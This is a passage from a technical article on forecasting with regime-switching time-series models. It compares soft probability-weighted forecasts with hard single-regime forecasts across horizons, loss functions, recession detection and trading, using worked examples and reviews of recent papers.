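This still ignores what the forecaster believed before the latest observation. To include that belief, the forecaster can use the distance weights in place of the densities in the Hamilton filter. If state 1 had a predicted probability of 0.71, multiplying 0.71 by 0.4 and 0.29 by 0.6 and rescaling gives it a current probability of 0.62, and applying the transition matrix gives 0.65 for the next period. The simpler calculation made state 2 the more likely regime, but this one makes state 1 more likely because a single mildly unfavourable observation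 is weak evidence that a persistent regime has ended.

Another fix is to train a classifier to predict the cluster from the observed variables. *Improving S&P 500 Volatility Forecasting through Regime-Switching Methods* (Blake, Gandhi and Jakkula, 2025) does this with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The classifier can learn which variables matter, so they don't need a common scale. One of the paper's methods clusters stretches of time by the distribution of the data and uses the classifier's most likely cluster. Another clusters them by their regression coefficients and uses the classifier's probabilities as weights. The weighted method was more accurate, but the two methods define the regimes differently, so the weights may not be the reason. The weighted method's classifier also learns from only one average observation per stretch of time, which is little data for estimating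 probabilities.

The simplest fix is to keep inverse-distance weights and fit the power a to past forecast errors, as with a sharpening exponent. This adjusts for the number of variables, since the fitted power rises as the distances become more alike. The power cannot correct for differences in how common or spread out the regimes are.

### An application to macroeconomic regimes

In *Tactical Asset Allocation with Macroeconomic Regime Detection*, Oliveira, Sandfelder and colleagues (2025) use the linear rule to choose among ten US stock funds. They derive the regimes from 127 monthly US economic series in the public database FRED-MD, using data from December 1959 to January 2023. They standardise the series and reduce them to 61 principal components, combinations of the series that together retain 95% of the variance.

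K-means with two clusters first separates the unusual months, which have the highest unemployment and the lowest consumer sentiment. A second round of clustering sorts the remaining months into five clusters, making six regimes in total. This round uses cosine distance, which compares the direction of two months' deviations from average and ignores their size.

Oliveira and colleagues describe the linear rule as "essentially the same" as fuzzy c-means, which is true of the weight formula with two clusters but not with five. With two, the linear weight on the first cluster is d₂/(d₁ + d₂), which is the plain inverse-distance weight and also the fuzzy c-means weight when m is 3. With five, a month exactly on a centre has a fuzzy membership of 1 whatever the value of m, but a linear weight of 0.25. Fuzzy c-means also uses the memberships to place the centres, whereas Oliveira and colleagues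 take the centres from k-means and calculate the weights afterwards.

The ceiling affects the way they combine the two steps. Simply sharing out the remaining probability among the five ordinary regimes would often leave each with less than the unusual regime, even in months that the first step had classified as ordinary. To avoid this, they give the unusual regime a score of

−P_max × log₂(1 − P₀)

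where P₀ is its weight from the first step and P_max is the largest of the five ordinary weights. They then rescale all six numbers to sum to one. The unusual regime ties with the leading ordinary regime when P₀ is 0.5, as intended. But P_max is at most 0.25, so a month with a P₀ of 0.9 ends up with a weight of no more than 0.45 on the unusual regime.

Oliveira and colleagues then count how often each regime follows each other regime and multiply the current weights by the resulting transition matrix. They find that the current regime is always the most likely one for the next month, but weights this flat can hide that. Leaving out the unusual regime, suppose a month lies exactly on the centre of a regime with a staying probability of 0.70, and the other four regimes are equally far away and have staying probabilities of 0.95. If departures are equally likely to go to any other regime, the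 next month's weights are 0.18 for the current regime and 0.20 for each of the others, so the current regime ranks last even though its true probability is 0.70. The weighting rule can therefore worsen a hard forecast as well as a soft one.

For comparison, Oliveira and colleagues fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which estimates the shape and share of each cluster by maximum likelihood. Its crisis probabilities were almost always close to 0 or 1, while the distance-based weights moved gradually. They regard the gradual weights as a more nuanced picture of uncertainty, but crowded distances would produce the same contrast even if there were no real uncertainty about the regime. The mixture model could also be overconfident, because with 61 variables and no restrictions it would have to estimate 1,891 variances and covariances for each regime from fewer than 800 months of data. Showing which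 weights are closer to the truth would require checking them against outcomes, which the paper doesn't do.

The naive forecast is hard because it uses only the regime most likely to prevail next month, ranking the funds by their past performance in that regime. The Black–Litterman forecast also takes its regime information from that regime, but blends it with average returns over all regimes. The ridge forecast is soft because it fits a ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients towards zero, in each regime and averages the predicted returns using the regime weights.

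The table gives the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return per unit of volatility, for portfolios that hold only the two, three or four funds with the best forecasts. Mean-variance optimisation uses past returns and covariances, but not regimes, to choose funds.

| Method | Regimes | 2 funds | 3 funds | 4 funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Hard | 0.981 | 0.899 | 1.065 |
| Black–Litterman | Hard, blended | 1.177 | 1.071 | 1.107 |
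| Ridge | Soft | 1.134 | 1.505 | 1.490 |
| Mean-variance | None | 1.128 | 1.104 | 1.129 |

The soft forecasts did best with three and four funds, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of soft weights, because the ridge forecasts predict returns from macroeconomic variables while the naive forecasts use only each fund's past record. A fair test would run the same ridge regressions with all the weight on the most likely regime. Oliveira and colleagues say fixing the current regime would be less effective, but they don't report such a test. The naive hard forecasts did worse than mean-variance optimisation in all three cases.

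The estimation window was also only 48 months long, or an average of eight months for each of six regimes. Predictors estimated from so little data are imprecise, so nearly equal weights may do little harm and may even help.

The clusters seem to contain some information. Ridge portfolios based on them had higher Sharpe ratios than those based on randomly assigned regimes (p = 0.004). But the comparison is across 12 portfolios that draw on the same ten funds in the same months, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

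### Weights that depend on an observed variable

In some models an observed variable determines the weights, so the forecaster needs neither centres nor a filter. The simplest is the threshold autoregression, which Tong introduced in 1978. It uses one equation when an observed variable z, often a past value of the series, is at or below a threshold c, and another when z is above it. Once z is known, so is the regime, and a forecast from that regime's equation alone has zero excess error if the model and its parameters are right.

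A smooth-transition autoregression, which Chan and Tong proposed in 1986, replaces the jump with a gradual change. In the logistic version, the weight on the second equation is

G(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ(z − c)))

where κ is the slope parameter. If z is 0.5 above the threshold, the weight is 0.73 with a slope of 2 and 0.99 with a slope of 10. As κ grows, the model approaches a threshold autoregression. As κ falls to zero, the weight becomes one half everywhere and the model becomes an ordinary linear one.

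The formula is closely related to the Gaussian posterior. With one variable and two clusters of equal variance, the posterior is also a logistic curve, whose slope is the distance between the centres divided by the variance. In the running example, after subtracting the lag term, this slope is 2/0.25 = 8.

A weight of 0.73 in a switching model is the probability that the outcome will come from one equation rather than the other, whereas in a smooth-transition model the outcome is centred on the 73–27 mixture of the two. With a regime gap of 2, the switching model's MSFE therefore includes 0.73 × 0.27 × 4 = 0.79 of unavoidable regime uncertainty, which the smooth-transition model does not have. Rounding the weight to 1 adds 0.27² × 4 = 0.29 to the MSFE in both models.

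Steep slopes are hard to estimate. With a κ of 10, the weight lies between 0.05 and 0.95 only when z is within 0.3 of the threshold, so few observations help distinguish a slope of 10 from one of 20, and the choice between them affects few forecasts.

Uncertainty about the threshold is a reason to mix forecasts even if the true change is abrupt. Suppose the estimated threshold is 0 with a standard error of 0.2, and z is 0.1. If the forecaster treats the error as normal, the probability that z is above the true threshold is 0.69. Committing to the equation for values above the threshold therefore has about a 31% chance of being wrong. Averaging the two equations with weights of 0.69 and 0.31 gives a smaller expected squared error than committing to one, and the weights change smoothly with z, much like those of a smooth-transition model.

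### Averaging over similar past cases

Similarity-based forecasting needs no regimes because it treats every past date as a prototype. The idea comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1995 case-based decision theory, in which people facing an unfamiliar problem rely on what happened in similar ones. The forecast is a weighted average of past outcomes. Each outcome's weight is proportional to exp(−b × distance²), where distance is the difference between conditions then and now, and the analyst estimates b from the data.

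For example, suppose growth is now 0.5, and past growth rates of 0.4, 0.9 and −0.5 preceded outcomes of 0.7, 1.0 and −0.6. With b equal to 2, the weights are 0.53, 0.39 and 0.07, and the forecast is 0.72. If past dates form tight clusters, a cluster's total weight depends on both its distance and the number of dates in it. The method then works much like the Gaussian posterior with equal spreads, and it accounts for how common each regime is without estimating its share separately.

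One published simulation compared similarity models with Markov-switching autoregressions. The data came from a process that alternated between a two-state and a three-state switching autoregression, so none of the fitted models was correct. When the lag coefficient was between 0.1 and 0.3, a three-state switching autoregression had the smallest error. When it was between 0.7 and 0.9, a similarity model with two switching intercepts did best. That model assumed states were independent from one period to the next, which may have helped it handle changes in the number of states.

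The similarity models predicted each value from all the other values in the sample, including later ones, so the simulation tests how well the models describe a series rather than how well they forecast it. The same study left recession quarters out of the US growth data and then predicted them. The similarity model with two intercepts was significantly more accurate than a linear autoregression and both switching models. But scoring only recession quarters favours any model that tends to predict low growth, even if it would often predict low growth in expansions too.

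Vercellino combines similarity with regimes by drawing forecasts from past paths of several series. Paths get more weight if they began in conditions similar to the current ones and led to a regime that often follows the current one. In a simulation with three true regimes, this did not reduce the average error, scored over the whole forecast distribution. The error was 0.0238, compared with 0.0233 for similarity weights alone and 0.0229 for a random draw from all past paths.

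The test had only 18 forecast dates, and the differences between Vercellino's method and plain similarity weights were not significant. The weights also appear to have been almost equal. Vercellino reports an effective number of past paths, which equals the actual number when all weights are the same. It averaged 161, about as many as were available, so the regimes could have had little influence on the forecasts.

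## What changes when the forecast looks several steps ahead?

The current regime is less informative about periods further ahead because it may end, and so may the one after it. The regime probabilities therefore drift towards their long-run values, and the soft forecast drifts with them. A hard forecast requires choosing one regime for each future period, which can be done in several ways.

### How fast the regime probabilities fade

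With two states, the probability of being in state 1 after h periods is

Pr(state 1 after h periods) = π₁ + ρ^h × (p − π₁)

where p is the filtered probability of state 1 now, π₁ is its long-run probability and ρ is persistence. Krolzig derives this by treating the regime itself as an autoregression with a lag coefficient of ρ. Each period removes the same share of the remaining distance from the long-run value, which in the running example is 20%.

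Suppose the forecaster is certain that the process is in state 2 now. The probability of state 2 is 0.85 after one period, 0.73 after two, 0.56 after four and just under 0.50 after five, and it keeps falling towards 0.25. If the process is in state 1 now, the probability of state 1 falls from 0.95 after one period towards 0.75, so it stays well above one half.

Krolzig points out that knowing the current regime is more useful when that regime is the rarer one. Being certain that the process is in state 2 moves that state's probability for the next period 0.60 away from its long-run value, compared with only 0.20 for state 1.

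The current regime's influence fades faster for US GNP, where persistence is about 0.65. If the economy is in recession now, the probability that it will be in recession is 0.59 two quarters ahead and 0.48 three quarters ahead.

### The soft forecast when only the intercept switches

If the lag coefficient is the same in both regimes, the forecaster can work forward one period at a time. For each period, the forecaster averages the two intercepts, weighted by the regime probabilities for that period, and adds the lag coefficient times the previous period's forecast.

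Suppose the process is known to be in state 2 and the last value was −1.25, the level the series settles around in that state. One step ahead, the average intercept is 0.15 × 1 − 0.85 × 1 = −0.70 and the lag term is 0.2 × (−1.25) = −0.25, so the soft forecast is −0.95. Two steps ahead, the average intercept is 0.27 − 0.73 = −0.46 and the lag term is 0.2 × (−0.95) = −0.19, so the soft forecast is −0.65.

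Krolzig gives a closed form for the same calculation. With μ for the long-run mean of the series (0.625 here) and T for the current date,

forecast for T + h = μ + φ^h × (y_T − μ) + (c₁ − c₂) × K_h × (p − π₁)

K_h = φ^(h−1)ρ + φ^(h−2)ρ² + … + ρ^h

The first two terms give the forecast without any information about the regime, and the third corrects it for the current regime. In the running example, K_h is 0.80 at one and two steps, 0.54 at four and 0.22 at eight, so the correction has mostly disappeared by the eighth step. Bessec and Bouabdallah note that the formula also holds if the noise variance switches.

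The correction can also grow before it fades, because each period's regime affects later periods through the lag. With a lag coefficient of 0.8 and a persistence of 0.9, K_h rises from 0.90 at one step to 2.42 at six, so the current regime affects the six-step forecast more than the one-step forecast.

If the mean switches instead of the intercept, the third term becomes (μ₁ − μ₂) × (ρ^h − φ^h) × (p − π₁), where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two means. When persistence equals the lag coefficient, this term is zero at every horizon, so the filter adds nothing to the forecast one step ahead or later.

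### Three ways to commit

The simplest hard rule is to assume the current state will last. Another is to choose the most likely state at each horizon. A third is to choose the sequence of states that is most likely as a whole, which the Viterbi algorithm finds without listing every sequence. Under each rule, forecasters feed the chosen states into the equation one after another.

In the running example, all three rules agree if the process is in state 1 now, because state 1 remains the most likely state and staying there is the most likely path. The rules differ if the process is in state 2. The most likely state changes to state 1 at the fifth step, but the most likely path stays in state 2 for any horizon up to 16 steps. Over that range, the most likely path gives the same forecast as holding the current state.

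The table compares the rules when the process is in state 2 and the last value was −1.25. Excess error is again the squared distance from the soft forecast, which is the conditional mean at every horizon.

| Steps ahead | Probability of state 2 | Soft forecast | Excess error, current state or likeliest path | Excess error, likeliest state at each horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | −0.95 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
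| 2 | 0.73 | −0.65 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.56 | −0.19 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 0.50 | −0.03 | 1.49 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 2.37 | 0.91 |
| 16 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 3.31 | 0.46 |

At very long horizons, mixing the regimes' forecasts gives a mean squared forecast error (MSFE) of 1.34. Committing to the most likely regime raises the MSFE by 0.39, and holding regime 2 fixed raises it by 3.52.

Forecasts based on the most likely path do badly because that path can still be very unlikely. Staying in state 2 for 16 periods has a probability of 0.074. It ranks first because thousands of other paths share the remaining probability, and the most likely of them, an immediate and lasting move to state 1, has a probability of 0.069.

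At 17 periods the order reverses, and the most likely path is in state 1 from the next period onward. A forecaster who used this path would predict 0.75 for the next period, although state 2 still has a probability of 0.85. The excess error one step ahead would rise from 0.09 to 2.89, only because the forecaster extended the horizon from 16 periods to 17.

Choosing the most likely state separately at each horizon avoids this, because the forecast for a given date does not depend on how far ahead the forecast extends. But the chosen states may form an implausible sequence. Over five periods, this method predicts four periods in state 2 followed by one in state 1. That sequence has a probability of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for staying in state 2 for all five periods.

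*Beyond Equidistant Assumptions* (2026) uses this second rule to forecast a newborn's sleep states over ten steps, or five minutes. The method simulates many sequences of states, drawing each state at random based on the previous one. The forecast for each step is the state that occurred most often at that step. The predictions became less certain as the horizon grew. Because sleep states are observed, the starting state was known, and all the added uncertainty came from possible changes of state along the way.

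Committing does worse as the horizon grows, even compared with ignoring the current regime and weighting the regimes' forecasts by their long-run probabilities. If the current regime is known, committing to it h steps ahead gives a smaller error than the long-run weights only when ρ^h is above one half, where ρ is the persistence. In the running example ρ³ is 0.51 and ρ⁴ is 0.41, so the long-run weights give the smaller error from the fourth step onwards. With the persistence estimated for US GNP, and ignoring that model's lags, they do so from the second quarter.

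### When the lag coefficients switch too

If the lag coefficient depends on the regime, the forecaster can no longer average the coefficients at each step and multiply the averages. The value of the series two periods ahead depends on the product of two coefficients, one for each period's regime. Because regimes persist, a high coefficient in one period makes a high coefficient in the next more likely, so the average of the product is larger than the product of the averages.

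Take a series with no intercept, a last value of 10, and lag coefficients of 0.9 in state 1 and 0.1 in state 2. The two states are equally likely now, and each has a staying probability of 0.9. Two periods ahead there are four possible paths:

| States in the next two periods | Probability | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.45 | 8.1 | 3.645 |
| 1, 2 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 |
| 2, 1 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 |
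| 2, 2 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.045 |

The correct forecast is the sum of the contributions, 3.78. The average coefficient is 0.5 in both periods, so multiplying the averages gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.5, which is a third too low. Three periods ahead, the correct forecast is 3.04, but multiplying the averages gives 1.25. If the regimes were independent from one period to the next, each of the four paths would have a probability of 0.25 and multiplying the averages would give the correct forecast.

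Summing over paths quickly becomes impractical. Two states give 256 paths over eight periods and more than a million over twenty. Krolzig avoids the list by keeping one number per state, a state-weighted mean. This is the probability of being in the state multiplied by the average value of the series when it is there. With an intercept included, the recursion is

Mⱼ(h) = cⱼ × Pr(state j after h periods) + φⱼ × Σᵢ pᵢⱼ × Mᵢ(h−1)

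where pᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from state i to state j. The forecast is the sum of the Mⱼ(h) over the states.

In the example, the state-weighted means after one period are 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 for state 1 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for state 2. After two periods they are

state 1: 0.9 × (0.9 × 4.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 3.69

state 2: 0.1 × (0.1 × 4.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.09

These add up to 3.78, as before. The number of calculations grows in proportion to the number of periods instead of doubling with each one. The recursion gives the right answer because it accounts for the tendency of high values of the series to go with state 1, which the overall average of 5 after one period does not reflect. Bianchi (2016), in *Methods for measuring expectations and uncertainty in Markov-switching models*, derives formulas for second moments as well as means, so a forecaster can also calculate how uncertain the forecast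 is.

The shortcut still appears in recent work. *Independent Component Discovery in Temporal Count Data* (Chaussard, Bonnet and Le Corff, 2026) models counts, such as those of gut bacteria, through hidden components that follow autoregressions whose intercepts and lag coefficients can both switch. Its soft forecast averages the regimes' equations at each step using the predicted probabilities, but it applies every equation to the same overall mean from the step before. From the second step onwards, this is the averaging of coefficients that gave 2.5 instead of 3.78.

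Chaussard and colleagues also offer a forecast along the likeliest path, "to prevent excessive smoothing across regimes". Such a forecast can change sharply at a particular date, as the real series may. But the soft forecast is smooth because the date of the change is uncertain, and predicting a sharp change for the wrong date gives a larger squared error than predicting a gradual one. A path forecast could beat their soft forecast because it multiplies the coefficients along one path correctly, but we would learn little from that about soft forecasts calculated with the exact recursion. In their application to five mice, models with two regimes forecast only slightly better than models with one.

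### How large are the gains in simulations?

For each design, Bessec and Bouabdallah simulated 2,000 two-regime series of 200 observations. The intercepts (or means), the lag coefficient and the probability of staying in state 1 were the same as in the running example. The probability of staying in state 2 was 0.70 or 0.85, and the noise parameter was 0.3 or 0.5. In some designs the noise also switched with the regime. At each date from observation 160, they re-estimated a switching model and a linear autoregression and used both to forecast up to eight steps ahead.

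The table shows the soft forecast's error divided by the linear forecast's error, for a switching intercept and a noise parameter of 0.5. The columns give this ratio for the root mean squared error (RMSE) and the mean absolute error (MAE) at each probability of staying in state 2.

| Steps ahead | RMSE, 0.70 | RMSE, 0.85 | MAE, 0.70 | MAE, 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
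| 2 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The largest gains over the linear model in any design were 12% in MAE and 7% in RMSE. The RMSE gain is probably smaller because squaring gives most weight to the periods just after a switch, which neither model predicts. More persistent regimes gave larger gains that lasted for more steps, as the closed form implies. The gains were slightly smaller with two series instead of one.

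Gains of this size are hard to detect from about 40 forecasts, even though the regimes were real in every sample. One step ahead, a standard test of equal MSFE favoured the switching model in 31% of samples on average. Beyond two steps, it did so in about 9%, not far above the 5% expected by chance.

Krolzig ran a similar simulation using Hamilton's estimated model of US GNP. One step ahead, the forecast errors had a standard deviation of 0.976 for the true model, 1.01 for fitted switching models and 1.03 for linear autoregressions. The true model's advantage over the linear autoregressions was therefore about 5%, and estimating the parameters and choosing the number of lags removed more than half of it. At twelve steps, the true model's advantage was 1% and the fitted switching models had none.

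### Where the error comes from

In these simulations, noise is the largest part of the soft forecast's error one step ahead. At longer horizons, Bessec and Bouabdallah found that unpredictable regime changes were the largest part, making up 40 to 65% of the total by average absolute size. Estimation error contributed 10 to 15%, and uncertainty about the current regime was negligible at every horizon.

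They conclude that switching models fail because the models misclassify future regimes, and that better forecasts require better predictions of the regimes. But the error from unforeseeable switches remains even when the current regime and all the parameters are known, so a better filter cannot reduce it. Only new information could, such as a leading indicator that shows when a switch has become more likely. The same switches also cause errors in a linear model's forecasts, so they explain why all the forecasts are poor at long horizons better than why the switching model's advantage is small. That advantage is small because the correction for the current regime fades, and because the lagged values in the linear model already capture part of it.

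Knowing the current state exactly would hardly have improved the forecasts. In these designs, a forecaster could round the filtered probability to 0 or 1, apply the transition matrix and lose very little accuracy. Committing to one future state would still make the forecasts considerably less accurate, because future states are very uncertain.

This result depends on the parameter settings. Bessec and Bouabdallah describe their settings as close to Hamilton's estimates for US GNP, but the simulated regimes are much easier to tell apart. Their two intercepts are at least 2.8 noise standard deviations apart (four or more if the noise parameter is a standard deviation instead of a variance), while the growth rates in the GNP model are only about two standard deviations apart. *Inference on filtered and smoothed probabilities in Markov-switching autoregressive models*, by Alvarez, Camacho and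 Ruiz, shows that the regime probabilities are less uncertain when the states are well separated, the shocks are small, and the regimes or the series are persistent. The simulations have well-separated states and fairly persistent regimes.

The closed form shows how much the current state could matter elsewhere. Uncertainty about it adds

(c₁ − c₂)² × K_h² × p(1 − p)

to the MSFE. With the running example's coefficients and an average p(1 − p) of 0.10, which corresponds to a regime classification measure of 40, this is 0.26 at one and two steps. That is about as much as the noise. At four steps it is 0.12, and at eight only 0.02. Better inference about the current state can therefore pay when the regimes overlap, but only over the first few steps.

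The simulations also leave out switching lag coefficients, a third regime and any error in the form of the model. Each could change the share of forecast error that comes from estimation or from the current state.

### Regimes that are never left

In some applications one regime is permanent, or nearly so. Its long-run probability is then 1, or close to it, and every forecast drifts towards the one that regime implies. Suppose regime 1 ends with a probability of 3% per period and regime 2 never ends. If the process is in regime 1 now, regime 2 becomes the more likely regime after 23 periods. But the most likely path stays in regime 1 for any horizon up to 115 periods, because the probability of a switch is spread over many possible dates.

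In *Frequentist forecasting in regime-switching models with extended Hamilton filter*, Okuyama, Schaffland and colleagues (2025) use a model with a permanent regime for university students who may form an intention to drop out of mathematics. They point out that a permanent regime makes exact calculation easier, because the date of the only switch determines the whole path. Someone who starts in state 1 has 11 possible paths over ten periods instead of 1,024, so summing over them is practical even when the lag coefficients switch.

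In the simulations, a typical student had about a 3% chance of switching in each period. Over a ten-period forecast window, the model identified 84 to 91% of the cases in state 2 and 87 to 92% of those in state 1. These rates are weak evidence that the model can predict a switch, because most of the state 2 cases were students who had switched before the window began, and the model only had to carry their state forward.

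In data on 119 real students, the model estimated that 111 (93%) were more likely than not to intend to drop out by the end of the study, but only 45 dropped out. Okuyama and colleagues stress that students who intend to drop out may not do so. The drift towards the permanent regime probably also contributed to the gap. With the other predictors at zero, the estimated probability of remaining without the intention was about 0.82 per period, so the probability of having formed it passes one half after four periods, even without any evidence from the student. More than half of the survey entries before dropout had missing values, and the filter does not update when a student's answers are missing. Choosing the most likely state therefore flags almost everyone eventually. The probabilities at least show which students reached a high value early and which only drifted there.

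## Does the answer change for a distribution, a turning point or a decision?

The case for the soft forecast depends on measuring accuracy by squared error. Under other measures, the best single number can lie closer to the hard forecast. Many users also want something other than a single number, such as a range of outcomes, a recession warning or a decision on whether to trade.

### Absolute error and near-exact hits

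In the running example, the forecast is 1.1 for state 1, which has a predicted probability of 0.71, and −0.9 for state 2. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the predictive distribution, which gives the probability of every possible next value, has two humps. Its mean is the soft forecast, 0.52. Its median, which the next value is equally likely to be above or below, is 0.83. Its mode, or highest point, is almost exactly the hard forecast, 1.1.

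The mean, median and mode are each the best forecast under a different measure. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that the mean is best under squared error and the median under absolute error. The mode is best when only exact hits are rewarded, and *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (Heinrich-Mertsching, 2021) notes that for count data this is essentially the only such measure. The next table scores the three forecasts in the running example, counting an outcome within 0.1 of the forecast as a hit.

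| Forecast | Value | MSFE | Mean absolute error | Chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft (mean) | 0.52 | 1.07 | 0.867 | 6% |
| Median | 0.83 | 1.17 | 0.825 | 10% |
| Hard | 1.10 | 1.41 | 0.863 | 11% |

The soft forecast has the largest mean absolute error of the three, by a small margin, because the hard forecast's occasional large misses count for less when errors are not squared. With this gap and noise, the hard forecast has a smaller absolute error than the soft forecast once the likelier state's probability passes about 0.70, and the median has a smaller error than both.

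The hard forecast's advantage in hits depends on the margin being narrow. If any outcome within 1.5 of the forecast counts as a hit, the soft forecast succeeds 85% of the time and the hard one 75%, because the wider band around 0.52 covers much of both humps.

Gneiting also cites Savage's 1971 theorem that, among measures that depend only on the forecast error, squared error and its rescaled versions are the only ones for which the mean is always the best forecast. So a forecaster should know the measure before choosing which number to report. In Gneiting's simulation of a volatile asset, a statistician who knew the true process forecast its conditional mean each day, while a pessimist always forecast 0.05. The statistician had a much lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but a slightly higher absolute error, 0.97 against 0.96. Forecasting the median instead would have lowered the statistician's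 absolute error to 0.86.

This matters because businesses rarely use squared error. In a 2007 survey that Gneiting quotes, 9% of respondents used it and 36% used absolute error.

### Forecasting the whole distribution

A forecaster can avoid choosing one number by reporting the whole predictive distribution. For a switching model this is a mixture of the regimes' distributions:

density of y = p × f₁(y) + (1 − p) × f₂(y)

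where f₁ and f₂ are the bell curves around the two predictors. If the noise variances are σ₁² and σ₂², the variance of the mixture is

pσ₁² + (1 − p)σ₂² + p(1 − p)D²

The first two terms add up to the average variance within the regimes. The third term is the variance between the regimes, which is the unavoidable regime uncertainty and makes up more than three quarters of the total variance in the running example.

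A forecaster who commits to state 1 drops both the third term and the second hump, and reports a normal distribution with mean 1.1 and standard deviation 0.5. The 95% interval of that distribution runs from 0.12 to 2.08, but the outcome falls inside it only 68% of the time.

The logarithmic score measures the damage. It is minus the natural logarithm of the density the forecast gave to the actual outcome, so lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, which Gneiting defines as one that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe.

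If the outcome is 1.1, state 1's distribution scores 0.23 and the mixture 0.57, so committing to state 1 improves the score by 0.34. If the outcome is −0.9, state 1's distribution scores 8.23 and the mixture 1.46, so committing worsens it by 6.77. Outcomes near −0.9 are about four standard deviations from the committed forecast, which gives such outcomes almost no probability even though state 2 has a probability of 0.29.

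The table gives the average scores. It includes a single normal distribution with the mixture's mean and variance, a common simplification.

| Reported distribution | Stated chance of an outcome below zero | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 29% | 1.27 |
| Single normal, same mean and variance | 31% | 1.45 |
| State 1's distribution only | 1.4% | 3.05 |

The single normal has the wrong shape because it peaks at 0.52, where outcomes are fairly rare, but it still does far better than committing to the most likely regime. If the series were economic growth, the committed forecast would give a 1.4% chance of a contraction when the true chance is 29%.

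Being nearly certain of the regime helps less under the logarithmic score than under squared error, because the average logarithmic penalty for missing the other regime shrinks only in proportion to 1 − p, while the hard forecast's excess MSFE shrinks with the square of 1 − p. Even a weight of 0.01 on state 2, far below its true probability, reduces the average loss relative to the correct mixture from 1.77 to less than 0.75.

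### Calling a recession

Sometimes the target is the regime itself, as when a central bank wants to know whether a recession has begun. Someone then has to turn the probability of a recession into a yes or a no.

Gneiting describes the general rule for such decisions, which is to choose the action with the lowest expected loss under the predictive distribution. Suppose a false alarm costs F and a missed recession costs M, and r is the probability of recession. A warning costs (1 − r)F on average and silence costs rM, so a warning is better if

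r > F / (F + M)

The probability cut-off for issuing a warning is one half only when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 0.20. If state 2 in the running example is recession, its predicted probability is 0.29. With a loss of 1 for a false alarm and 4 for a miss, the average loss is 0.71 from warning and 1.16 from not warning. The forecaster should therefore warn of a recession even though expansion is the most likely regime. This rule needs calibrated probabilities, since regime probabilities that are too close to equal can fall on the wrong side of the cut-off.

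A cut-off of one half also rules out early warnings in this example. If the process is known to be in state 1, state 2 is not the more likely regime at any horizon, so the forecaster can recognise a recession only after it has started.

A model that forecasts output well may be poor at identifying recessions. In *Model Averaging in Markov-Switching Models*, Guérin and Leiva-Leon (2015) fitted 50 switching models of US employment growth, each with employment in one state as an extra variable. The model with Ohio's data fitted national employment so well that standard Bayesian averaging, which weights models by their likelihood, gave it a weight of almost 1. But its recession probabilities were the worst of the 50, and the best came from the model with Virginia's data.

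Guérin and Leiva-Leon therefore weight each model by how well its past recession probabilities matched the official record of recessions. They measure this with the quadratic probability score (QPS), which is twice the Brier score, and make each model's weight proportional to 1/QPS. In a dynamic version, the weights change every month and a forgetting factor discounts older performance. With a factor of 0.99, performance two years ago counts 78.5% as much as last month's, and with 0.95 it counts 29% as much.

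They first tested the method on 1,000 simulated data sets, each with 200 observations and 20 candidate variables. When the weights were dynamic and each model used one variable as a regressor, the QPS with little noise was 0.027 for the new weights and 0.447 for likelihood weights. With the most noise, the scores were 0.311 and 0.358. In the low-noise case, likelihood weights did no better than always stating the long-run probability of the rarer regime, one third, which would have scored about 0.444. This is probably because the extra variables switched with the same regimes and absorbed the changes in level that identify them. Where the models treated both series as outcomes, static likelihood weights did slightly better than static QPS weights in most designs.

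They then forecast US recessions from January 1979 to March 2014, when five recessions took up 13.2% of the months. The table shows the QPS for models that pair national industrial production with employment in each state. It also includes a switching model of industrial production alone and the "anxious index", the probability of a fall in real GDP in the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

| Forecast | Current month | 1 month ahead | 3 months | 6 months |
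|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic QPS weights (factor 0.99) | 0.092 | 0.129 | 0.188 | 0.227 |
| Dynamic likelihood weights (factor 0.99) | 0.150 | 0.176 | 0.219 | 0.237 |
| Equal weights | 0.109 | 0.144 | 0.198 | 0.228 |
| Industrial production alone | 0.102 | 0.138 | 0.193 | 0.231 |
| Anxious index | 0.141 | 0.161 | 0.186 | 0.226 |

For the current month, the QPS weights reduced the score by 39% compared with likelihood weights, a statistically significant difference. Adding 50 state series and a weighting scheme improved the score by only 10% over the model without state data, which scored 0.102. That model also beat the survey, so the weights explain little of the advantage over the survey. The survey is also at a disadvantage because it is quarterly and covers falling GDP instead of official recessions. At six months, no method in the table did noticeably better than a constant forecast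 of 13.2%, which would have scored 0.229, although nobody could have known in advance to use 13.2%.

The QPS of yes-or-no calls is twice the share of wrong calls, so a forecaster who rounded every probability to 0 or 1 would have to be wrong in fewer than 4.6% of months to beat the score of 0.092.

These forecasts used revised data. In a separate test with the data available at the time, the models with national employment put the probability of recession above 0.5 by April 2008, four months after the official start of the recession but well before its official announcement. They detected the end late because employment recovered slowly. The models with industrial production detected the start late but the end accurately. So one cut-off and one indicator may not suit both turning points.

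### When changing course is costly

Unlike revising a recession call, trading costs money. Suppose one investor holds a share of stocks equal to the probability of a good regime, and another holds only stocks when that probability is above one half and no stocks otherwise. If the probability goes from 0.70 to 0.62, 0.74 and 0.66, the first investor trades a total of 28% of the portfolio and the second trades nothing. If it goes from 0.52 to 0.48, 0.53 and 0.47, the first trades 15% and the second moves the whole portfolio three times.

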